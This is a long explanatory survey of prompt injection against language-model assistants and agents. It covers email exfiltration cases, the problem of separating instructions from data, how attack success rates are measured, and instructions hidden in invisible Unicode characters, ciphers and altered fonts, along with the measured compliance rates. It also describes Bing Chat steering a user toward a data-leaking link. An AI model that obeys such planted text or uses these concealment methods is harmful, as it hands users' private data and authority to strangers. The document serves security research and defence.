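# Security risks from capabilities of language models that go beyond text generation

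## How language models read text and act on it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do a growing number of assistants that search the web, sort email or write and run code for a user. A stranger who can get text to the model, for example by sending an email or publishing a web page, can sometimes change what the assistant does for its user. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It works when the model follows the attacker's text as if it were a legitimate instruction. The text need not look like an instruction to a person, or even be visible to one, because models can read much that people cannot.

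### Tokens, context and tools

Before a model processes an email, software splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words or single characters, and converts each token into a number. The model uses this sequence of numbers to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This randomness means the same input can produce different answers. A model that receives a page as text gets the characters but little of the page's appearance, so it processes white letters on a white background like any other letters.

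The context is everything a model reads at one time. For a typical assistant, it contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), then the user's request, then whatever the software has retrieved, such as search results or messages. All of this forms one sequence of tokens, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), attributes many of the security problems of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and there are serious arguments that no labelling will ever make the separation reliable.

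A language model by itself can only write text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, that takes actions in several steps. The developer's instructions list the tools and the format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. On long tasks the context fills up, so the agent software has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, a process Willison describes as compaction. Text from outside can therefore influence an agent's work well after the step that loaded it.

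### One email in an inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a paragraph telling the assistant to forward some of the other messages to an outside address. Willison (2023) discusses a similar case in *Prompt injection*, starting from a prototype by the developer Justin Alvey that searched its owner's email and sent replies on spoken command. Willison points out that, by default, nothing stops such an assistant from following instructions it finds in a message.

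The attack works only if the instruction reaches the model, the model can read it and follows it, and the resulting action does harm.

Delivery by email is easy, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. But an assistant that loads only subject lines, or only messages from known contacts, will never have the attacker's paragraph in its context. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, describe other routes, through a web page that a search retrieves or a passage that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chat. They also found that instructions in a software package could affect the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but were much less reliable inside larger programs, where delivery could fail. Copilot selects which snippets of code go into the context, by rules that its makers keep private.

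Plain English is trivial for a language model to read. The harder cases are hidden instructions, which reach the model but which a person looking at the same message does not see or recognise. Willison recounts that the researcher Mark Riedl put a note to Microsoft's Bing in white text on his white academic profile page, and Bing then described him as a time travel expert. In *Stealing emails via prompt injections*, Heinzelmann and Port (2025) tested an AI email client and found a way to conceal an instruction in a formatted email so that the model still interpreted it, without the user interacting with it directly. Attackers can also place text in images, encode it, or use characters that no screen displays. The inbox attack does not strictly require concealment, but hiding the instruction removes the chance that the user notices and questions it.

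A model may read the instruction without following it. It may correctly summarise the twentieth email as "a message asking for other emails", or it may warn the user. Researchers define the compliance rate as the share of trials in which a model follows an injected instruction. Because output varies from run to run, one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse again.

The last step depends on what the assistant can do. Willison's own example was a translation program that an injected instruction caused to answer in pirate English, which he conceded was harmless. An assistant that has no means of sending data cannot forward the user's mail, even if the model follows an instruction to do so. But assistants can have unexpected ways to send data, and Willison (2026) describes one in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. When a user asked this commercial assistant to summarise recent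 mail, an instruction in one email caused it to submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to the attacker's online form. It could do this because a rule let the product load images from a Google domain, which also hosted forms that could store data. The company has since fixed the flaw. Sending private data to an attacker in this way is called exfiltration. An assistant can also cause harm without any tools, because a summary that omits or misstates an important email can hurt the person relying on it.

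Hardly any study tests all four steps at once, so it matters which ones a given result bears on.

| Kind of evidence | Steps it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on unusual or invisible text | Reading, sometimes compliance | Whether the text would get through a real product, and with what effect |
| Agent benchmarks and attack competitions | Compliance, and harm inside simulated accounts | Delivery, because the organisers arrange for the text to arrive |
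| Demonstrations on products | All four, for one product at one date | How often the attack works, and whether criminals use it |
| Searches of web pages and email traffic | The first half of delivery | Whether any model read the text or followed it |
| Tests of defences | The step that the defence should block | The remaining steps, and attacks that the testers did not try |

### Latent capabilities and the attack surface

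A latent capability is something a model can do that its developers did not set out to offer and that appears only when an input requires it. Broad training on internet text gives a model many abilities at once, including some that, NIST notes, the developer does not want. An email assistant is not marketed for decoding ciphers, but if its underlying model can decode them, a line that looks like gibberish to the user and that a filter for suspicious phrases does not catch can still work as an instruction. NIST describes a related gap in safety training, in which a model can understand an input that is unlike anything it learned to refuse.

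Latent capabilities matter mostly at the reading step, but the attack surface, the set of all points at which an attacker can influence a system, covers the whole chain. A chatbot with one user and a text box has a small attack surface. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers, Chu (2026) argues that filtering inputs and outputs is enough for such a chatbot. This seems too generous to filters, which NIST regards as open to attack themselves. Chu also argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot enlarges the attack surface. Giving an agent access to an inbox is a clear example.

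If a model can read an email account, anyone who can send a message to that account can put text into the model's context. If it can browse the web, anyone who can publish a page can do the same. Instructions in an image may get past a filter that checks only text. Code execution mainly affects what happens after the model reads the text, because an instruction it follows can become a command on a real computer. Memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions, lets an attack take effect in a later session. Chu gives the example of a document that an agent finds during a routine web search, which corrupts its memory and affects an unrelated task weeks later.

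Greshake and colleagues built assistants to test several of these additions, using OpenAI models including GPT-4. An assistant with email and an address book sent the injected instruction to its user's contacts, where other assistants could read it, so the text could spread like a computer worm. An assistant with a memory saved part of the instruction in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and then the instruction took effect again. An assistant that could search or fetch a web address collected new instructions from the attacker's server. All the emails and pages were mock-ups, and the researchers removed randomness from the models' output to make the runs repeatable. The tests are good evidence that such attacks are possible, but they give almost no idea of how often the attacks would succeed.

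In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) attributes the risk of data theft to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An inbox assistant that can send mail has all three from the start.

### Injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the application and types the instruction into it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in outside content, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. The inbox attack is indirect, and its victim is the user.

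In jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, the user is the one trying to get forbidden output, such as dangerous instructions that the developer has trained the model to refuse. Willison (2024) insisted on the distinction after seeing people use one term for the other. It matters in practice because refusal training teaches a model to recognise dangerous requests, and a request to forward an email is not dangerous in itself. The same request would be legitimate if it came from the user. A model that resisted every jailbreak could therefore still forward the user's emails to an attacker.

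The categories partly overlap. NIST counts jailbreaks as a type of direct prompting attack, but notes that attackers can also put jailbreak techniques into planted text. Greshake and colleagues observed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak but complied when the text arrived indirectly.

### The first demonstrations

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples of text that made GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, ignore its instructions. The prompt asked for a translation into French, but the text to be translated contained an instruction to disregard that request and print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases.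 A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, and the security company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI the same month, but Willison made the name popular. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers promptly got it to post nonsense and a threat against the president.

In November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured two attacks in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, using 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. The first tried to make the model print a phrase of the attacker's choosing, and the second tried to make it reveal the developer's prompt. The second succeeded in up to 23.6% of cases. With a hateful phrase as the target, the first succeeded in 13.8% of cases on the smallest GPT-3 model and 58.6%, the highest rate, on the most capable, though the rate did not rise consistently with size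 among the models in between. One plausible explanation is that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's instructions. These models are long obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

In all these cases, the attacker typed the instructions directly. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023 and tested it on Bing Chat, which could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. They hid an instruction in a page on their own machine and played the part of the user. The chatbot tried to learn the user's name, then urged the user to follow a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. The hidden text gave the chatbot this goal and told it not to raise suspicion, but the model generated its own persuasion, including flattery and talk of an exclusive community.

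### Attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Much of the evidence on prompt injection consists of these rates, which are easy to misread because studies differ in what they count as an attempt and a success.

If an assistant obeys instructions planted in an email 5% of the time, and an attacker sends ten such emails to each of many users, at least one email will work on about 40% of the users (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. Researchers could therefore correctly report a success rate of 5% per email or 40% per user for the same assistant.

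*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak study that compared success rates based on different numbers of tries. The study reported a rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. For its own method, it generated 392 responses to each harmful request and judged the most promising one; for the rival, it judged a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. With 50 tries per request, at a setting that makes output more random, the success rate was 0.83. An earlier study had reported 0.31 for the same requests with one try each. The two studies used different judges, so the gap is approximate, but most of the elaborate jailbreaks in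 the earlier study scored below 0.83 on the same model.

An attack's success also depends on its goal. When Perez and Ribeiro tried to make the model print a phrase they chose, their success rate rose from 58.6% to 70% only because they replaced a hateful phrase with a harmless one.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If the true success rate is α, a judge reports on average (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems with the same true rate of 0.5 and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second, the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, and the second system looks safer only because of the judge's errors.

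For agents, an attack's measured success rate also depends on where counting starts. The chance that an email does harm is the product of the chances that it reaches the model, that the model can read it, that the model complies, and that compliance causes harm, each given the steps before it. An experimenter who pastes the instruction straight into the context sets the first factor to one. A 30% success rate in that experiment is a much weaker result for the attacker than 30% of all emails sent to real users, because spam filters and the assistant's own selection of messages would keep some of those emails from reaching the model. Counting matters less when the aim is only to show that an attack is possible, because one success is enough.

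## Why instructions and data are hard to separate

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack that programmers know how to prevent. Their method has no equivalent inside a language model, and most theoretical arguments for pessimism about preventing prompt injection start from that difference.

### Parameterised queries and role markers

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname. A carelessly written program builds the command by pasting whatever the person typed into a line of SQL. The database receives a single string of text, so someone who types the right punctuation can end the surname early and add a command, such as one that deletes the orders.

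In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname. The database works out the command's structure before filling in what the person typed, so it can only treat that text as a value to compare with the surnames on file. If someone types a command, the database looks for a customer whose surname is that command and finds none. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that SQL injection was solved this way, rather than by better recognition of malicious queries. The protection covers every possible input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

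To summarise an email, a language model has to read it, and it processes the email and the user's request in the same computation. The structure of the task is therefore not settled before the untrusted text arrives. Developers use special tokens to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool. Outsiders often cannot forge these markers because, as *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) notes, the software that cuts text into tokens keeps the genuine ones out of message contents. But even a genuine marker is only one more input to the model's prediction. Its effect depends on what the model learned in training about text that follows such markers, so it does not restrict the model in the way that a placeholder in a query restricts what a database can do with a piece of text.

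Some evidence suggests that models learn this imperfectly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles. It then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When real user messages were marked as tool output, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76–88% across four open models that they were user text, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool. The style of the messages affected the result more than the marker did. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the planted commands that registered least as user text succeeded 2% of the time, and those that registered most succeeded 70% of the time. The largest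 of the four models had about 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the biggest commercial models.

### The confused deputy

The best-known statement of the pessimistic case is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. David C, a technical director whom the agency identifies only by that name, argues that a database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, while in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions and highlighting the data all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be, and he worries about the years before defences are widely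 adopted. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had adopted the remedy. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures and LinkedIn among the organisations breached in that decade.

David C suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. The phrase adapts an idea from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at the computing company Tymshare. Customers there shared a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler would save debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company stored its billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the notes. The customer had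 no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler serving "two masters" with no way to keep their authority separate. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging notes. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

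An email assistant similarly acts with its user's authority over the inbox, and a stranger who cannot open the inbox can try to make the assistant use that authority for them. Hardy could fix the compiler because each write happened at a known point in the program, where a programmer could specify whose authority applied. But when a model requests to forward a message, nothing in the request shows whether the user's words or the stranger's led to it. David C therefore thinks the ordinary confused deputy can be fixed but the language model cannot.

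Models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, but this doesn't mean the problem can't be fixed. They have no built-in distinction between French and English either, and they rarely confuse the two, so training can evidently produce reliable distinctions in a system that only predicts tokens. However, hardly anyone gains from making a model mistake French for English, while an attacker can keep rewriting an email until the model treats its text as instructions. Whether learned separation can withstand such attacks is partly an empirical question. David C's wording is mostly cautious; he sees "a good chance" that no complete solution will come.

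### Measuring separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. The paper describes a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. A probe x, which is a short extra request, is added to one input or the other. The separation score is the average difference between the outputs g(s, x + d) and g(s + x, d). If a model simply joins its two inputs, moving the probe makes no difference and the score is zero.

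Nobody can compute this average over all possible texts, so the researchers built a practical version that uses SEP, a set of 9,160 test items. In one item, the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains the word "murder", the model almost certainly answered the probe. The practical score counts only the items where the model answers the probe when it is part of the instruction. It is the share of those items where the model does not answer the same probe when it is part of the data.

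Nine models of that period scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and the larger or newer model in a family often did worse than its sibling. Prompts that carefully labelled the data raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models to 95.5%, but the share of probes they answered when they should have dropped from 67.8% to 50.0%. Part of the gain therefore came from the models getting worse at following instructions in general.

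A high score on this test does not prove that a model can resist an attacker, because the probes are harmless questions that make no attempt to deceive. The test also put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, although developers train models to obey users too. GPT-4 helped to generate the test items, which may have favoured it, and even with a score of 95.3% it answered roughly 400 probes that it should have ignored. The problem has persisted since 2024, at least in small models. In 2026, Penman measured a score of 24.3% for Qwen3.5-9B after correcting a fault in the grading.

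### Marking data inside the model

If markers in the text are too weak, developers can try to mark the data in the model's internal representation, where an attacker's text cannot change the marks. Every token enters a model as a long list of numbers, and normally the word "send" gets the same list whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the list for each data token by taking its numbers in pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The surrounding software selects which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from. The researchers then trained the altered models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

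ASIDE raised SEP scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with normal models that had the same training and special marker tokens. To check that the rotation was responsible, the team removed it from the probes alone, and the models followed the probes almost twice as often. An earlier design, which added a learned offset to the data tokens instead of rotating them, gave no consistent gain, apparently because the difference faded in the model's later layers.

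The effect on attacks was more modest. Average success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injection but only from 45% to 36% on another, and one of the six models did slightly worse on the second. An unforgeable mark reliably identifies where a piece of text came from, but the model still has to learn what to do with that information.

Penman's method leaves the original model unchanged and adds small trained components that adjust its internal numbers wherever the software has marked text as untrusted. The SEP score rose from 24.3% to 98.8%, and the success rate of one set of prewritten attacks fell from 99.0% to 0.5%. An attacker who used a copy of the model's weights to optimise the planted text still succeeded on 72% of 50 items, though additional training against such attacks reduced this to 14%. No text can create or remove the marks, but the model's response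 to a mark depends partly on the text itself, which an attacker can exploit.

Both methods also assume that the software knows in advance which text is data, and the ASIDE researchers tested only single exchanges.

### Impossibility proofs

Several papers from 2026 try to turn the pessimistic argument into a theorem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, require that a model's decisions about refusing, using tools or saving to memory depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how it is written. Their proof has three parts:

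- The model represents trusted and untrusted text in overlapping ways. The best possible guess about where a piece of text came from is then wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far apart the two sets of representations are and equals 1 only if they do not overlap at all.
- Untrusted text enters the same computation that produces the decisions.
- There are endless ways to write the same content, and training can cover only finitely many of them.

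They conclude that no defence working purely inside such a model can guarantee the property. The theorem assumes that the architecture does not enforce a separation between instructions and data, and that the model, not an outside program, makes the decisions.

I think this proves less than the title suggests. The third part shows that training cannot guarantee how a model behaves on text it has never seen, which is weaker than showing that the model will misbehave on some of it. The required property is also an odd definition of safety, because a model that forwarded the user's mail whenever an email asked, in any wording or encoding, would satisfy it. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation that their theorem does not cover, but attacks on ASIDE models often succeeded. In their own experiment, two small models refused all five attacks, which is compatible with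 the theorem because it does not predict how often attacks succeed.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe all at once. If prompts are arranged along a line from safe to dangerous, the filter leaves all the safe ones unchanged, right up to the border. Continuity then forces it to leave the border prompt unchanged too, and that prompt is not strictly safe. The proof is correct, but it applies to few real defences. The paper itself excludes training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on its output and filters that block prompts instead of rewriting them.

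*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes a different argument, based on missing information. Suppose an email says that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent cannot check whether this is true. If the true and false versions of the email look the same, any fixed rule must accept both or reject both. The paper's theorem does not prove that such identical-looking pairs always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify. Human clerks have the same problem, so companies give them ways to check, such as a known phone number.

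### Whether learned resistance could be enough

These arguments don't establish how often attacks succeed. They are compatible with a model that follows half of all planted instructions or one in a billion. Pant and colleagues say that imperfect defences are still worthwhile, and people rely on spam filters that offer no guarantee either. Developers have reported large gains in resistance, so it is reasonable to expect that learned separation will become good enough for many uses.

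How reliable a defence must be depends on the task and the attacker. If one attack in 10,000 succeeds, someone who sends a planted instruction to a million assistants would succeed about 100 times. That may be tolerable if the worst result is a misleading summary, but may not be if the assistants can make payments. An average success rate can also mislead, because attackers do not choose their texts at random. Penman's defence stopped nearly all prewritten attacks but failed most of the time against optimised ones. David C concludes that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which seems right even on an optimistic view of training.

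### When the user wants the text followed

Perfect separation would not solve the problem, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The agent should send the report if the user told it to do what the document says, but should treat the sentence as content to summarize if the user asked for a summary.

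A parameterised query can keep data separate from commands because the programmer knows beforehand that a surname, for example, will never need to be a command. A user who tells an assistant to "do what this email asks" removes that certainty, because to do the job, the assistant must treat some of the email as instructions. If it obeys the whole email, it gives the sender the user's authority. Chang and colleagues hold that the authority a user delegates this way stays limited by the task and the system's policies. This rule is sensible, but applying it takes judgement. A request to confirm attendance at a meeting probably falls within the task, but a request to attach last year's contracts probably does not.

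An agent has to let what it reads change its behaviour. A programming agent that sees an error message, for example, should try something else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a model therefore cannot recognise hostile text by checking whether the text affected its actions. False information can also do damage without containing any instruction. If an email gives the wrong account number, an agent that correctly follows only its user may still send money to that account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives this as a reason why separating instructions from data is unlikely to be enough on its own.

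*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a formal guarantee for agents that give up some of this flexibility by following a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the software must permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could misuse. The proof also assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call. It does not cover agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, and an assistant told to do what an email asks can hardly have a complete plan before reading it.

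## Experiments on reading text that people cannot see

A model's ability to keep instructions apart from data matters only once it has read the text. Researchers have tested whether models can read instructions hidden in invisible characters, ciphers, altered fonts, images and sound. The better experiments separately measure whether the model then obeys the instructions, but many report a single success rate that combines reading and obeying.

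### Characters with no shape

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard assigns a number to every character, and a font supplies its shape. Some characters have no shape by design, such as those used to join two letters or combine several emoji into one. Readers can't see these characters, but their numbers are still in the file, and people can copy and paste them without knowing.

A tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, works from characters' numeric codes, regardless of how they look on screen. If it has no entry for a rare character, it can often use the bytes that encode the character instead. *Out of Sight* (2026) gives this as the reason invisible characters still reach the model. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document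 and a data file, and kept the 130 that had no visible effect in any of them. It warns that other programs may display some of these. In 2024, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* linked to a file with the blog's name hidden between two brackets. Some readers saw empty brackets and others saw garbled symbols.

That file used tag characters, an invisible copy of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text and later reused them for some emoji. In January 2024 Riley Goodside, who had published the first well-known injection examples, showed that ChatGPT followed an instruction written in tag characters inside pasted text. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who built a tool for displaying such text, concluded that the characters must have appeared in training data. That August, Microsoft fixed a flaw in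 its Copilot assistant that involved the same characters. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) considers a harmless use of invisible text, hiding it in assignment briefs to catch students who paste them into a chatbot.

Reading tag characters is a good example of a latent capability, because no developer had a reason to offer it. But the demonstrations are too few to establish how often models follow text written in these characters.

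### Reverse CAPTCHA

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) is the most careful measurement so far. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs, and this test reverses the idea by using text that only the program can read. It has 30 trivia questions, each with an ordinary visible answer and a hidden instruction to reply with a different word. Graves counted a reply as compliance only if it contained the hidden word and not the visible answer.

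The hidden instructions came in two encodings. One spelled out each letter as a pattern of zero-width characters, rather like Morse code, and the other used one tag character per letter. There were also four levels of hint, which the model received in the system prompt:

- No hint at all.
- A statement that particular invisible characters were present and encoded an instruction, without the method of decoding.
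- The complete decoding rule.
- The complete rule again, but with the hidden instruction phrased as an attack that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions.

Including a control version of each question with no hidden text, there were 270 cases. Five models answered them with and without a tool for running Python code, with three repetitions in most conditions, for a total of 8,308 graded answers. The table gives the compliance rates, averaged over both encodings and all four hint levels.

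| Model | Without code execution | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Code execution made such a difference because it turned a difficult reading task into an easy programming task. When models with the tool complied, they had typically written a short program to decode the characters. This is a concern for agents, since many can run code as part of their normal work.

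These averages are much higher than an ordinary attacker could expect, because three of the four levels included a hint. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1% for models that could not run code and 0% to 11% for models that could. With code execution and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed the tag-character instructions every time. Graves therefore interprets the hinted results as measuring whether models can decode invisible text when prompted to, and the unhinted results as measuring whether they do so spontaneously.

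The second measure is the relevant one for a stranger's email, because the stranger doesn't write the system prompt. Graves argues that some attackers can influence the system prompt, for example through the description of a tool the developer has installed. That is possible, but a model that decodes a message because its system prompt describes the code is arguably doing what the developer wants. The figures without hints aren't negligible, since an attacker can send many messages.

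The encoding that worked best depended on the model. With code execution and a hint, GPT-5.2 complied about 70% of the time with zero-width characters and almost never with tags. Claude Opus 4 complied 48–68% of the time with zero-width characters and 100% of the time with tags. Graves suspects that differences in tokenisers or training data are the cause, but did not test this. Graves also generalises that Anthropic's models comply more often with tags, but Claude Haiku 4.5 complied slightly more often with zero-width characters (27.5%) than with tags (22.5%) when the results with and without tools are combined.

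The paper also includes an overall ranking, which is labeled as covering the tests with code execution but appears to pool the results with and without it. Haiku's 25.0%, for example, is exactly the mean of its rates without code execution (0.8%) and with it (49.2%). The order of the models is the same either way, but most of the pooled rates are about half the actual rates with code execution, so the table above is the better source for those rates.

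A similar problem affects the comparison between attack phrasing and harmless phrasing. Opus and GPT-5.2 complied less often with attack phrasing (23.9% against 32.0% for Opus, 6.1% against 11.8% for GPT-5.2), but Sonnet complied more often (59.6% against 43.7%). The attack phrasing always came with the full decoding rule, while the figures for harmless phrasing appear to average the other three hint levels, including the one with no hint. Sonnet's increase may therefore reflect better hints. The decreases happened despite better hints, which suggests that Opus and GPT-5.2 sometimes decoded the instruction and declined to follow it, although the attack messages were also longer and so perhaps harder to decode.

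The hidden instructions were all harmless requests for a different word, and a model that followed them might well still refuse to forward someone's mail. The test covered models from only two companies. Both have since released newer models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on those. The automatic grading was also imperfect. Haiku's accuracy on control questions fell from 82% to 62% when it could run code, which Graves attributes mainly to longer answers that the word-matching program misjudged.

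### Ciphers, and the difference between decoding and obeying

Ciphers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can check whether a model recovered the message before they look at what it did next. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that Bing Chat could decode and follow an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. This was early evidence of a latent capability, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the models involved are no longer in use.

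In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, Chen, Chen and Yu (2026) tested eight models in October 2026, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They hid instructions in skills, which are files of reusable guidance that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skills often come from third parties. The main test used a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet. Unlike the trivia test, this test included attacks that would do real damage. Each of the 139 cases paired an attacker's instruction with a legitimate task.

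| Model | Decoded the full instruction | Attack succeeded | Success among decoded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 84.2% | 47.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.2% | 31.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.8% | 20.9% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 25.9% | 11.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.4% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 15.1% | 5.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

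Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 decoded the instruction about equally often, but the attack succeeded 14 times as often on Sonnet. Qwen decoded more instructions than either but almost never carried them out. It would have looked like one of the most vulnerable models in a study that measured only decoding, and its low attack success rate alone might have suggested that it couldn't read the cipher.

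Even the decoding rate reflects both a model's ability and its willingness to try. GPT-6-Sol decoded 25.9% of these messages, but it attempted only 33.1%. In a harder version, which put a layer of real encryption under the Caesar cipher and gave the agent a decryption script, it attempted 97.8% and decoded 94.2%. The model could therefore read the simpler cipher but usually didn't try. It is unclear why it tried more often in the harder version, because the resources available to the agent also differed. Qwen's decoding rate fell from 78.4% to 38.8% in the harder version. In some runs it decoded the first layer, identified the result as a prompt injection and stopped.

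The success rates are probably higher than attackers would get with ordinary skills, because the files contained a visible request to decode the message and, in the main test, the agent also had a guide to the cipher. Removing the guide and not naming a cipher in the request reduced the success rate from 31.7% to 13.7% for Gemma-4-31B but hardly changed it for Muse-Glimmer. The researchers had also shortened the files. With the original, longer files, the success rate in the harder version fell from 40.3% to 1.4% for Gemma-4-31B and from 36.0% to 8.6% for Muse-Glimmer. They did not test the longer files on the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

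Skills also suit an attacker unusually well, because an agent loads a skill to follow its instructions, whereas it usually loads an email to report its contents. But the request to decode was inside the attacker's own file, so this attack doesn't need the influence over the system prompt that was needed for most of the high rates in Graves's test. The visible request might make a person suspicious, but two programs for screening skills flagged almost none of the files.

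Strong models of late 2026 seem able to decode simple ciphers when something draws their attention to the ciphers. How safe they are from this attack depends mostly on what they do with the decoded text, which varies enormously between models of similar ability.

### Altered fonts

An instruction can be hidden from people without being encoded. A font determines which shape appears for each stored character, so someone who alters the font can make a file display one sentence and contain another. A model that receives the stored text gets a plain English sentence that the human reader does not see.

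Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used such fonts in two experiments. The first tested whether a model asked to read a document would relay a hidden corporate slogan or political message to the user. This happened more often with PDF files (70.0% for slogans and 63.3% for political messages) than with web pages (46.7% and 20.0%). The researchers attribute the gap to interference from the web pages' formatting code. A single copy of the hidden text succeeded about 10% of the time, and repeating it raised the rate to as much as 50%.

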